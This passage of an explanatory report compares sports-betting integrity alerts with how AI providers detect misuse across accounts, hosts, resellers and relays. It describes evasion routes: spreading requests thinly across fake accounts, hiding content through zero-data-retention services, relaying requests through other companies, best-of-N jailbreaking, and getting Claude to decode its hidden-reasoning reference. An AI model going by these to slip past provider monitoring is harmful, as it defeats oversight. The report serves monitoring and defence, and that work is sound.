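A third monitoring body, the lotteries' association ULIS, recorded 1,037 football alerts in 2025, including 421 at its highest "red" level, according to the Council of Europe. That year IBIA reported 110 football alerts and Sportradar 618 suspicious matches. The three bodies cover different matches and use different thresholds, and none of these numbers is an estimate of how many matches were fixed. Britain's Gambling Commission treats the number of reports it receives as a sign of both the underlying risk and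 how vigilant people are.

### Published detection models

The services do not publish their full methods, but researchers have described similar ones. According to the University of Liverpool's *Anti-Match Fixing*, Sportradar and UEFA, European football's governing body, asked Forrest and McHale to evaluate Sportradar's system in 2015. They found it reliable enough for UEFA to base sanctions on its evidence, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport has since accepted such evidence in match-fixing cases. Their evaluation carries weight because they had access to a commercial system, although Sportradar helped commission the work.

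*Integrating multiple data sources in match-fixing warning systems* (Ötting, Langrock and Deutscher, 2018) tested whether a service should monitor the amount of money bet as well as the odds. It used matches from Serie B, Italy's second division, where investigators had proved that some matches were fixed. One model predicted how much money people would bet on a match. Another predicted how many goals each team would score, and the researchers used this to calculate the expected odds. They then looked for matches whose betting volumes or odds were far from the predictions.

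Tracking both the odds and the amount of money bet detected fixing more reliably than tracking only one. In a busy market, honest bets can hold the odds steady while a fixer stakes an unusual amount, and in a quiet market a modest stake may move the odds a long way. The proven cases of fixing make this study more informative than most, but they are an imperfect test because matches without such proof may also have been fixed.

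Winkelmann and colleagues took the idea into live betting. A large European bookmaker gave them second-by-second records for 1,097 Serie B matches from 2018 to 2021, which they combined into one-minute totals. Their model predicts the stakes on each team in the next minute from:

- the team's popularity with bettors and its chance of winning before kick-off
- the score, any red cards and recent goals
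- the minute of the match
- a hidden level of market activity, which the model estimates from the stakes so far.

The first three account for many innocent causes. For instance, the model's typical stake on a team more than triples when an opposing player is sent off. The hidden level accounts for the general excitement of a match, which changes slowly. Without new events, half of an unexplained surge would remain about 45 minutes later.

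The researchers flagged any minute in which the stakes were above the 99.8th percentile of the model's predictions. This gave 195 flags in 174 matches. The average flagged stake was about 19 times the overall average, and a few were much more extreme. In June 2020, bets on Pisa in the seventh minute of a match at Salernitana were 166 times the predicted 99th percentile.

Winkelmann and colleagues found no evidence that the flags reflected match-fixing. Bets placed by fixers should win unusually often, but the backed team won in only 17.1% of the flagged cases, and someone who put the same amount on every flagged bet would have lost 40% of the total stake. The opponents were also more likely than the backed team to score in the next few minutes.

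The number of flags is not suspicious either, because chance alone would produce about twice as many as the researchers found. Even if the model were perfect and every match honest, about one minute in 500 would exceed a 99.8% threshold. In roughly 200,000 minutes of betting, counting each team separately, that would be about 400 flags.

No fixed matches are known from those seasons, so the study cannot show whether the method would catch one. The method also judges each minute separately, and its hidden level follows the recent stakes. A fixer who raises stakes gradually could therefore escape detection, because each increase raises the prediction for the next minute and no single minute may look extreme. The study had no data on individual bettors, which might have shown whether one person was behind a surge.

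Another approach is to look for what unusual matches have in common. Deutscher, Humphreys and colleagues (2017) compared the amounts bet on 1,251 matches in Germany's top division and found consistently higher amounts when either of two referees was in charge. No single match would have revealed this pattern. It does not prove that the referees were corrupt, but it could help an investigator decide where to look.

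### What makes betting easier to monitor than AI use

Betting odds are public, and they move in response to bets from people the observer knows nothing about. A researcher with a good forecasting model can therefore notice an unusual market without seeing any customer records. AI use has no equivalent public signal. A provider charges the same for a request whether it is part of a coordinated campaign or someone's homework, and outsiders can't see any of the activity.

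Analysts also know when to look, because anyone who wants to profit from a fix must bet before the match ends. More importantly, every bet on the corner kicks in a match goes into the same market, whichever account it comes from, so the bets an analyst needs to compare are already grouped together. An AI provider has to group related activity from different accounts itself before it can check whether the total is unusual.

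The bookmaker knows within hours of the last suspicious bet whether it won, so Winkelmann and colleagues could use the results to test their flags. A result does not prove or rule out a fix, since long shots sometimes win fairly and fixes sometimes fail, but it is more information than an AI provider usually gets. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user came back.

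Most fixers want money, which limits how well they can hide, because a fix is not profitable if they bet too little. Distillation is similar, because a company needs a large number of another model's answers to train its own. But many people who misuse AI have political or military aims, or want a single piece of dangerous information, and they may need only a few conversations.

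## How often betting alerts are right, and what they miss

No published figure shows how often betting alerts are right. Sports bodies seldom learn for certain whether a suspicious match was fixed, and the few available percentages measure different things. False alarms and missed cases both occur. Analysts have raised suspicions about players against whom there was no evidence of wrongdoing, and the National Basketball Association (NBA) closed an inquiry into bets that later led to guilty pleas.

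### Innocent reasons for strange bets

The International Tennis Integrity Agency investigates corruption in professional tennis, and bookmakers send it alerts about suspicious matches. In its quarterly figures, ITIA (2026) warns that "an alert on its own is not evidence of match fixing". It lists other possible causes:

- **Incorrect odds.** If a bookmaker sets a price too high by mistake, experienced bettors rush to take it and the price drops sharply.
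- **Fitness, fatigue or form.** Anyone at a small tournament can see a player limping in practice and bet on the opponent.
- **Playing conditions and personal circumstances.** Strong wind may suit one player's style, or a player may have had bad news from home.
- **Well-informed betting.** Some bettors simply know more than the bookmaker.

*Sports World Banks on These Guys to Uncover Betting Scandals* (*Sports Illustrated*, 2023) gives an example of the last cause. In February 2023, a mechanical fault delayed the University of Missouri basketball team's flight to a game at Mississippi State. College teams that arrived late had failed to beat the bookmakers' handicap in all 13 recent cases, so news of the delay was valuable to bettors. A betting fund noticed unusual bets on Mississippi State and called U.S. Integrity, an American monitoring company. The query confused Missouri's athletic director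 because it reached him only six minutes after the pilot had announced the fault.

The company's chief executive, Matt Holt, suspects that someone on the plane or in the control tower passed on the news. The bettors had private information, but nobody had arranged the result, and the authorities let the bets stand.

The ITIA once received an alert about an early-round doubles match at Wimbledon, investigated it fully and found no evidence of wrongdoing. An alert like this is probably a false positive, although a lack of evidence does not prove that the match was honest.

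### What the published totals count

IBIA reported 300 alerts in 2025, and that year investigators used its data to prove 54 matches corrupt. These figures don't give the precision of its alerts, because the 54 are matches whose cases ended in 2025. Investigations can take years, so many of the matches were probably played earlier. Dividing 54 by the 300 alerts from 2025 gives 18%, but if all 54 matches dated from 2023, when IBIA issued 187 alerts, the result would be 29%.

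Investigators may also have asked for IBIA's data on matches that never raised an alert. For most of the other alerts, it is not known whether the match was fixed. Some cases are still open, and others may have too little evidence to prove either a fix or an innocent cause. Counting all of these as false alarms would understate the system's accuracy, and leaving them out would probably overstate it.

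Matches are not independent of one another either. The 2025 sanctions applied to only 24 players, umpires, clubs and teams, so one case often covers several matches. IBIA's esports alerts reached 48 in the second quarter of 2024 and fell to 12 in the third. IBIA's chief executive, quoted by the trade news site SoloAzar, attributed the earlier increase mainly to one linked case. Dozens of alerts can therefore be right or wrong together, depending on whether the service has identified a corrupt group or made one wrong assumption. AI providers face the same problem when they count accounts instead of campaigns.

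U.S. Integrity reports a much higher success rate. In the Public Gaming Research Institute's *College athletics using technology to help prevent illegal sports betting activity* (2023), Collin Pratt, a senior associate at the company, says it sends 15 to 18 alerts in a normal month and that about half of them end in "suspensions, bans and arrests", which would be roughly 100 cases a year.

Most of those cases may have nothing to do with fixing. A league can suspend an athlete for betting on its games, and a coach can lose a job for revealing an injury. Front Office Sports' *To Catch A Cheat* quotes Jim Brown of Sportradar, who thinks sharing private information is the most common integrity problem in the United States. An alert can therefore be right by Pratt's standard even if everyone on the field was trying to win.

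In *Sports Illustrated*'s article from the same month, "half" refers to something different. Holt says that analysts flag suspicious activity three or four times a week, find a plausible explanation in about half of the cases, and issue alerts only for the rest. That is about 13 to 17 flags a month, but only seven to nine alerts. Pratt's figure of 15 to 18 alerts is closer to Holt's number of flags, so one of them may have used the word "alert" more loosely. If so, Pratt's 50% could be the share of cases that survived a first review, and the share that ended in punishment could be lower. Neither article has enough detail to settle this.

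### The 2016 tennis analysis

In January 2016, BuzzFeed News and the BBC published an investigation into match-fixing in tennis that included a statistical search for suspicious players. The reporter John Templon explains in *How We Used Data to Investigate Match Fixing in Tennis* that he took 26,000 professional men's matches from 2009 to 2015 and selected those in which the chance of winning implied by a player's betting odds moved by more than 10 percentage points before the match. This happened in about 11% of matches, or nearly 2,900.

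Templon then asked whether some players lost these matches more often than the opening odds implied. Fifteen did so "startlingly often". If the opening odds were accurate, four of them had less than a one in 1,000 chance of losing as often as they did. One player lost 15 of the 16 matches in which bookmakers cut his chances by at least 10 percentage points.

The test was better than flagging large movements alone, because it required the results to match the betting over several years. Its serious weakness is that an honest player should also do worse than the opening odds when news of an injury moves the price. Suppose the opening odds give a player a 50% chance of winning each of 16 matches. The probability of losing at least 15 is about 1 in 3,900. If bettors learn of an injury before each match and correctly lower the player's chance to 40%, that probability rises to about 1 in 300. Larger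 drops would raise it further.

The calculation also treats each match as independent, but a bad knee can affect a player for a whole season. When an analyst tests many players, a few will have unlikely records by chance. Chance could explain some of the fifteen but is a poor explanation for the four extreme cases, because an analyst would have to test thousands of players to find four such records by luck. Repeated injuries or badly set opening odds are more plausible innocent explanations for those four.

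BuzzFeed News did not name the players. Templon explained that he had only public betting data, while tennis authorities and bookmakers could examine accounts, phones and bank records. But BuzzFeed News released its method and anonymised data, including the odds and year of each match. Old odds are easy to look up, so removing the names gave little protection. Outsiders soon used the material to identify the top suspects, as ProPublica's *Who's Behind the Tennis Racket* describes.

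One of the players identified was Lleyton Hewitt, a former Wimbledon champion. The method had flagged 15 of his matches, 13 of which he lost. The blog post *No Evidence of Lleyton Hewitt Fixing Matches* (2016) examined eight of them, picked at random, with help from a professional tennis analyst. It found other explanations, including injury, a return after a long absence and poor opening prices. Explanations are easy to find after the event, so this check was not conclusive, but the data had never supported an accusation. A company that shares AI misuse alerts could do similar harm to an innocent customer if the alerts included enough detail to identify them.

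Templon's first step selected one match in nine based on price movements, but official alerts are much rarer. AP's *4 Wimbledon, French Open matches flagged for unusual betting* reports that tennis's former integrity unit received 53 alerts in a quarter with more than 31,000 matches, or about one per 585 matches. Like IBIA's totals, this count presumably leaves out most price movements that analysts could explain.

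### The bets on Terry Rozier

On 23 March 2023, Terry Rozier, then a guard for the Charlotte Hornets, left a game against the New Orleans Pelicans after about nine minutes, citing a foot injury. Bookmakers had already noticed unusual bets that he would fall short of his expected statistics, and U.S. Integrity circulated an alert the same day. The NBA investigated and found no violation of its rules.

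Federal prosecutors reached a different conclusion and in October 2025 charged Rozier and five others over a scheme to bet on inside information. *Fifth guilty plea leaves Rozier alone for betting trial* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Deniro Laster, a childhood friend of Rozier's, sold information about the game to other members of the group. They allegedly passed it to a gambler, Shane Hennen, who placed about $61,200 in bets against Rozier's statistics.

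In May 2026 prosecutors added bribery and fraud charges. Reuters' *Terry Rozier asks judge to throw out charges from gambling probe* (2026) reports their claim that Rozier agreed to accept $100,000 to take himself out of the game. Rozier pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say he did not know that anyone was betting on his statistics. They cite a text in which Laster told someone not to tell "chum" about the bet, and they say "chum" was Rozier. Prosecutors reply that the messages were not about sports gambling.

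On 2 December 2026 Laster became the fifth of the six defendants to plead guilty. He admitted agreeing with others to use non-public information on a sports bet, but he did not mention Rozier. His lawyers say he is not cooperating with the prosecution. Rozier's trial is due to begin on 8 February 2027.

The alert now looks correct about the betting, whatever the jury decides about Rozier. But anyone measuring alert accuracy in 2024 would probably have counted it as a false positive, because the league had investigated and found nothing. The NBA could interview a player and ask for his cooperation, while prosecutors could demand messages and financial records from everyone involved and give defendants a reason to plead guilty. The measured precision of alerts therefore depends partly on how much power the investigators have.

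AI providers are in a similar position to the NBA. They can read the records they kept and question a customer, but they cannot search the customer's phone. When a provider closes an alert without finding an explanation, "unresolved" is usually a more accurate label than "innocent".

Hennen's record also suggests that linking cases can be more useful than examining each one alone. According to 95.3 The Score's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026), he was indicted in three federal gambling cases, some involving point-shaving, in which players deliberately keep the score within a range that suits the bettors. A gambler who makes unusual bets on one basketball game could have inside information or just strong opinions. If the same gambler placed suspicious bets on several unrelated games, coincidence is much less likely.

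### What a sports court accepts as proof

UEFA excluded the Albanian champions, KS Skënderbeu, from the 2016–17 Champions League after its Betting Fraud Detection System flagged dozens of the club's matches. The club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). In *Skënderbeu v UEFA* (2016), CAS considered how much betting evidence can prove and ruled against the club.

UEFA had to establish the club's involvement in match-fixing to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". The case was about the club's eligibility for a competition, so UEFA did not have to prove which players took part or who paid them.

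The panel distinguished the system's numbers from the analysts' interpretation of them. It accepted the two together as valuable evidence, but held that the numbers needed support from external evidence for the same conclusion.

Another case involving an Albanian club shows that reliable evidence does not guarantee a valid punishment. After a hearing in January 2018, CAS set aside the Albanian football association's sanctions because the association's rules provided no proper legal basis for them. The panel stressed that it was not questioning the betting evidence and again called UEFA's reports a valuable tool.

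Skënderbeu also took its dispute with UEFA to Switzerland's highest court, which hears challenges to CAS awards. Football Legal's *KS Skënderbeu Case* (2020) reports that the court rejected the challenge in March 2020 because the club could not prove that CAS had violated its procedural rights. The ruling did not establish that the detection system was scientifically sound.

### Lower leagues, unregulated bookmakers and small bets

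If monitoring makes one market too risky, a fixer can move to another. Many alerts do come from less prominent competitions. All 23 tennis alerts that the ITIA received in the last quarter of 2025 concerned events below the main men's and women's tours, and ten came from the lowest level of tournament. All 34 of IBIA's table tennis alerts in 2025 came from competitions outside the sport's international federation.

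This is weak evidence of displacement. The ITIA warns against comparing levels of tennis by their alert counts, because there are many more matches at the bottom than at the top. Lower-level players also earn less, so fixers may always have preferred them. To show displacement, researchers would need to find that after monitoring improved at the top, suspicious betting fell there and rose elsewhere. Similarly, finding a lot of misuse on an AI platform with little scrutiny does not show that the operators came from a better-guarded one.

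Fixers can also bet with unregulated companies. Sportradar's Brown thinks they most likely do, because they need a market that will take large bets. Investigators rarely see those companies' customer records, so nobody can use the number of alerts from licensed bookmakers to estimate how many fixes go unnoticed.

The third option is to bet on a small part of a game, such as one player's rebounds. A single player can fix the outcome of such a bet without losing the match. In another such case, described in CBS News' *Ex-Pistons star Malik Beasley negotiating plea deal over sports betting charges*, prosecutors accuse Beasley of altering his play in certain 2024 games to benefit bettors. He has pleaded not guilty, though his lawyer said he was negotiating a plea deal.

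A fixer's large bets stand out more in a small market, which may be why bookmakers noticed the Rozier bets before anyone had investigated him.

The fixes that monitors know about may be the careless ones. "My fear is that we're only catching the easy ones", Holt told *Sports Illustrated*. In one such case, in April 2023, a man at a betting counter in Cincinnati tried to bet more than $100,000 on a college baseball game between Louisiana State and Alabama. Few people bet on such games. U.S. Integrity confirmed within minutes that the bet was irregular, and Ohio's regulator told bookmakers to stop taking bets on the game. Security cameras had recorded the man texting Alabama's coach while he made the bet, and the university fired the coach within a week.

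### More alerts or more fixing

An increase in alerts can mean more match-fixing, more monitoring or more betting. ITIA has warned that its alert count may rise because it is asking bookmakers for more information.

Dividing by the number of matches helps a little. Sportradar found 1,212 suspicious matches among 850,000 in 2022, or one in 701, and Brown attributed the increase over earlier years to more oversight. In 2025 the company reported almost the same rate, one in 709, although it had meanwhile made much more use of AI to find cases. The rate alone doesn't show whether fixing stayed about as common or whether better detection made up for a fall.

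The trend in IBIA's alerts about African events depends on whether they are adjusted for the size of the betting market. Alerts rose from 18 in 2021 to 28 in 2025. Online betting revenue in Africa grew from $3.0 billion to an estimated $8.4 billion over those years, so alerts per billion dollars fell from six to about three. Neither measure tracks fixing directly, since bettors in Africa also bet on European football and people elsewhere bet on African matches.

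A fairer comparison would follow the same competitions and bookmakers for several years, apply the same detection rule throughout, and wait for investigations to finish. Monitoring services rarely keep all of these conditions fixed, because they keep adding customers and improving their software. An AI provider could do better by running an old detection rule alongside each new one for a while. If the old rule also produces more alerts on the same kind of traffic, the improved software cannot have caused the increase.

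## What to record, and what each company can see

An AI provider can look up a past request only if it kept a record of it, and the most revealing records, the prompts and answers, are the ones customers most want deleted. OpenAI's developer documentation separates this "customer content" from "system data", which includes account details, billing information and usage statistics. A provider can delete the content and still keep the system data, in which case it may know that fifty accounts belong together but not what any of them asked for.

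### Six kinds of record

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The task, and wording that recurs across accounts | Harmful and innocent work can read alike | Very high: trade secrets, health details, passwords |
| Timing and volume | Automation, shared working hours, traffic that jumps between accounts | Honest applications are automated too, and an operator can spread requests thinly | Low for one request, higher over months |
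| Payment details | One payer behind several accounts | A stolen card points to its victim | High |
| Network and device details | Shared addresses, machines or proxies | Offices and VPNs put strangers behind one address | Fairly high: location and habits |
| Sign-up data | Batches of similar new accounts, false identities | Cautious people also use throwaway email addresses | Moderate, but high for identity documents |
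| Tool use | Files the model opened, programs it ran, systems it reached | Security testers and attackers use the same tools | Very high: internal files and working credentials |

Some misuse is recognisable only from the content of conversations. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to request quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Each request was mundane, but the manager's briefings to a director revealed the purpose by explaining how to route goods through another country to avoid European trade controls. Records of timing and payment would have looked like those of ordinary office work.

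Account records are better evidence that someone is hiding than of what they are doing. The reseller account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application had a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used. Within days the account had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude. These details suggested a reseller but gave no sign of virology work. The researcher in the bird flu case used a privacy-focused email service and connected through rented American servers, precautions that a journalist protecting a source might also take.

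A correct link between accounts doesn't show that all of them were misused. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russia-based team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. A monitor that treated every linked account as evidence of weapons work would have been wrong about those eight.

Volume per account is just as unreliable. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of roughly 850 per account. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is unremarkable for one person.

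Tool use matters more as models do more work on their own. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies log what each tool returns, which documents the model retrieves, and whether one step's output becomes a later step's input. This is a position paper that doesn't test its recommendations, and it concerns security within a single application. But tracking how outputs become inputs could also help a provider detect a task split across conversations, where the output of one appears in another.

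Tool records can reveal a model that no provider can monitor. A China-based military researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could see that the self-hosted model existed, but does not report what the researcher asked it to do.

A company can also keep a label, such as a classifier's score, instead of the text. This is much less intrusive, but if the classifier judged each conversation separately, every part of a well-split task may have a low score. Without the text, nobody can go back and compare the parts.

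### Who holds which records

| Who | Prompts and outputs | Identity of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, with its own customers | Sees them, and keeps them unless it has agreed not to | Knows the account holder, who may be serving other people |
| Provider, through a host | Depends on the host and the model | Often knows little |
| Cloud host | Can scan them, and keeps all, some or none | Knows the customer's billing and network details |
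| Routing service | Handles them in transit and may keep them | Knows its own customers, but not their use of other services |
| Reseller | Can save everything | Knows how its customers pay and connect |
| Person running an open-weight model | Has everything on their own machine | No company sees the requests |

The evidence an investigator needs may be split between two companies. For Claude on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, Microsoft manages identity and billing. Anthropic might therefore recognise a suspicious prompt without knowing much about the customer, while Microsoft might notice that several subscriptions share a payment card.

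A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model adds another layer between its users and the company supplying the model. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot into a free assistant for programmers. The company supplying the model would see programming questions coming from a restaurant's account.

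Hou and colleagues examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI access for use by other programs, and traced 1,588 routes from these projects to 64 AI services. On 19% of the routes, the software could select or rotate accounts. The AI service checks credentials and allowances account by account, so every request can pass even when the accounts' combined use far exceeds one person's allowance. On 83% of the routes, the software sent requests directly, mostly by imitating the official app or website, so a request in the official format may not come from someone using the official product. On half of the routes, the software also rebuilt the prompt or the conversation history, so what the service stores as one conversation may differ from the one the user had.

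Resellers have the fullest view because they can see both the prompts and the paying customer. They could notice a pilot, but their business depends on keeping customers away from the provider's controls. Some also sell the data they see. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own relay through a shell company. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that it is meant to collect training data.

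### The Moonshot and DeepSeek relays

Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests for its Kimi model to Anthropic and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded 300,000 requests this way in ten days, most of them to Claude Opus. It used fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models, and it wanted Claude's hidden reasoning too. Claude returns a coded reference to this reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. A provider that records where it issued each reference could connect the two sessions when the reference reappears in the second.

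The forwarded requests exposed what Moonshot's customers were doing. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese army, supplied surveillance data about one person, collected from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer building a system for a state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies.

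DeepSeek chose which customers' requests to relay to Claude Opus. It searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, tagged the users of those tools, and relayed some of their requests. One of these users was an IT operator whose requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Others were engineers in China building a police system that compared people's movements with police records. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026, but it does not say how many were relayed customer requests.

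Xiaomi, the electronics company, answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and replayed them through Claude. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts in 20 days. The timestamp on each request shows when Xiaomi replayed the session, not when the customer wrote the prompt, so an analyst can't use it to infer the customers' working hours.

The account holder and the person using Claude can therefore be different. One Moonshot account could involve a false name, a company that controlled the account, and an engineer who had never signed up for Claude. Banning the account interrupts the relay, but the engineer can continue with Kimi. It would also be a mistake to blame Moonshot's staff for the surveillance work. Stolen keys create the same problem. Hackers whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's API key for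 about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the account holder would have looked like the attacker during that time.

The relays also gave Anthropic an accidental view of activity on other companies' platforms. This is direct evidence that a frontier provider can sometimes see misuse by people who chose a different model, but it is a poor basis for an early warning system. Moonshot and DeepSeek decided what to forward, so the requests are not a fair sample of how people use their models. Anthropic is also trying to shut the relays down, which would end this view. The customers had probably not agreed to have their requests forwarded to Anthropic, and the traffic from the three companies contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people.

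### What the cloud hosts scan and keep

The large cloud hosts publish rules for monitoring the models they offer. The table combines documentation from Microsoft, AWS (Amazon's cloud business)'s *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Bedrock is AWS's service for AI models. Its rules can vary by region, and the table uses the documentation for AWS's European cloud.

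| | Microsoft (models it hosts itself) | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scans | Prompts and outputs in real time, and signs of repeated abuse | Automated checks that depend on the model | Use of its generative AI services, with automated classifiers |
| What it keeps | A sample of prompts and outputs after signs of abuse | Flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days | Suspicious prompts to ordinary Google models for up to 90 days; all traffic to "Advanced AI" models for up to 30 |
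| Who may read it | Authorised Microsoft employees | AWS staff, for flagged Fable traffic | Authorised Google employees, for flagged prompts |
| Who is exempt | Customers approved for modified monitoring | Customers approved for zero data retention | Customers with a Master Agreement, for ordinary Google models; approved projects, for some Advanced AI models |

At Microsoft, AI models do the first review without storing the text. An employee who needs to look further must get a manager's approval, use a secured workstation and retrieve requests by their ID. Microsoft's current page gives no storage period, but an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025) put it at up to 30 days. For customers with modified monitoring, Microsoft doesn't store prompts for abuse review or let employees read them, but automated checks may still run as each prompt arrives. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate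 without human review.

Google's "Advanced AI" category includes all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and several families of OpenAI models. Under a separate arrangement for its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may keep logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days and turn the text into anonymised "shingles" (the term normally means short overlapping fragments) to analyse patterns of use. For customers with a Master Agreement, no Google employee reviews these logs.

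That exemption depends on the customer's contract, not on the risk of a particular request, so someone who steals a key from an exempt company could benefit from its privacy terms. An automated classifier might still flag the thief's requests, but an investigator might have no text to read afterwards.

Microsoft and AWS do not pass stored prompts from these services to the models' developers. If an operator splits a campaign between OpenAI's own API and Bedrock, OpenAI and AWS therefore each hold only part of the evidence. According to Google's page, customers using Fable 5 must share their data with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data stays in Google Cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's detection software runs there, or one of the pages may be out of date.

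### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing the request. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers, and normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for other API customers for up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company always keeps because the law requires it to report them.

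A single-conversation monitor still works under this arrangement because it needs the text only while the model is answering. But a cross-account monitor has no earlier text to compare.

The platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude sent its traffic through the United States to disguise its location and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Its developers were easier to observe than the scientists because they did their own programming through resellers and fake accounts outside that service. After Anthropic's bans in May 2026, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

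This case shows that customers can exploit the gap, but one platform is weak evidence of how often zero-retention customers do so. Most presumably want zero retention because, as they say, they handle other people's confidential information.

### The dispute over keeping prompts

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and its other most capable models, on every platform that offers them. It argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen business credentials are hard to detect unless someone can compare current traffic with normal use.

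Anthropic searched 30 days of stored activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and identified about 35 research efforts. Some had notable potential for harm, but most were ordinary civilian science, so the search also exposed the work of many researchers who were doing nothing dangerous.

The rule upset customers who had chosen cloud hosts for their privacy. AWS promised in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that Bedrock would not store prompts or share them with the models' developers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Fable customers now had to let AWS send their data to Anthropic, where people could review it. The security analysts at Securosis wrote that AWS had broken its deal with customers. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention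 Policy* reported that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms.

AWS has since changed course. AWS's *Data retention* describes the sharing mode as "legacy", and AWS now stores and reviews the Fable data itself.

In August OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The company accepts that looking at one exchange at a time is not enough, and the software looks for patterns across related requests. The text stays on the customer's systems or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the prompts.

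Anthropic announced a similar compromise in September. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of it. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, backing the plan. Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention until the system is ready. On Bedrock, this exemption ends on 31 December 2026.

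The two companies now disagree less than their announcements suggest. Anthropic accepts limits on its access. By default, none of its staff can read stored conversations. Only a small group may review flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each review. Anthropic deletes unflagged data after 30 days unless the law requires keeping it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. It may keep flagged content and have people read it where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

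Customer-held storage suits a bank that worries about a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It works less well for detecting a campaign spread over several customers, because the evidence is in separate stores and somebody has to compare them. Sending alerts to the customer helps only if the customer is honest, since a reseller that obtained such an account would learn which of its requests had attracted attention.

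A thirty-day retention period would be long enough for some cases. In the campaign against Takaichi, the status report came about two weeks after the refused request. But if an operator practised in spring and attacked in autumn, the records of the practice would be deleted before the attack. The Russia-based drone team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the operation until mid-May, so sign-up records could be useful long after a provider had deleted the early prompts.

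The bigger problem for catching pilots is that the rule covers so few models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only the Fable and Mythos models, most recently the 5.2 versions added on 9 November 2026. Customers with zero data retention can still use older and weaker Claude models without Anthropic keeping their prompts. Almost all the misuse in Anthropic's September report took place on models outside the rule. If an operator practised on one of them through a zero-retention service and then moved to Fable, Anthropic would have a record of the content from only the second stage.

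## Linking accounts that belong to one operator

Two accounts that use the same payment card may belong to one person, or to a couple who share a bank account. A provider with millions of accounts constantly sees such matches and needs a consistent way to weigh them. The usual approach is to treat the accounts as a graph, or network, in which each account is a point and a line connects any two accounts that share a feature, such as a card, a network address or an unusual prompt. A cluster of closely connected accounts may belong to one operator.

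The rarer a shared feature is, the more it should count as evidence that two accounts belong to one operator. Thousands of strangers may use the same university network, but very few people share a payment card.

### What a shared feature is worth

Statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, deciding whether records in two databases describe the same person. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the guide to a record-linking program from Britain's Ministry of Justice, explains the standard method. It uses two probabilities for each feature:

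- *m* is the chance that two records agree on the feature if they belong to the same person.
- *u* is the chance that they agree if they belong to different people.

A match on a feature multiplies the odds of a common owner by m/u, where m is the probability that two accounts with the same owner match on that feature and u is the probability that two accounts with different owners do. The logarithm of m/u is the feature's weight, and analysts can add the weights of several features.

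Suppose a share p of all accounts has a certain feature. An unrelated account then has a chance p of having it too, so u = p. If an operator's accounts always share the feature, m = 1 and the weight is log(1/p). With logarithms to base 10, each point of weight multiplies the odds by ten. (Splink uses base 2, which changes the units but not the conclusions.)

The sum starts from the odds, before any evidence, that two accounts belong to the same operator. These odds are tiny because almost any two accounts picked at random belong to different people. This made-up example starts at 1 in 10 million, or −7 as a base-10 logarithm.

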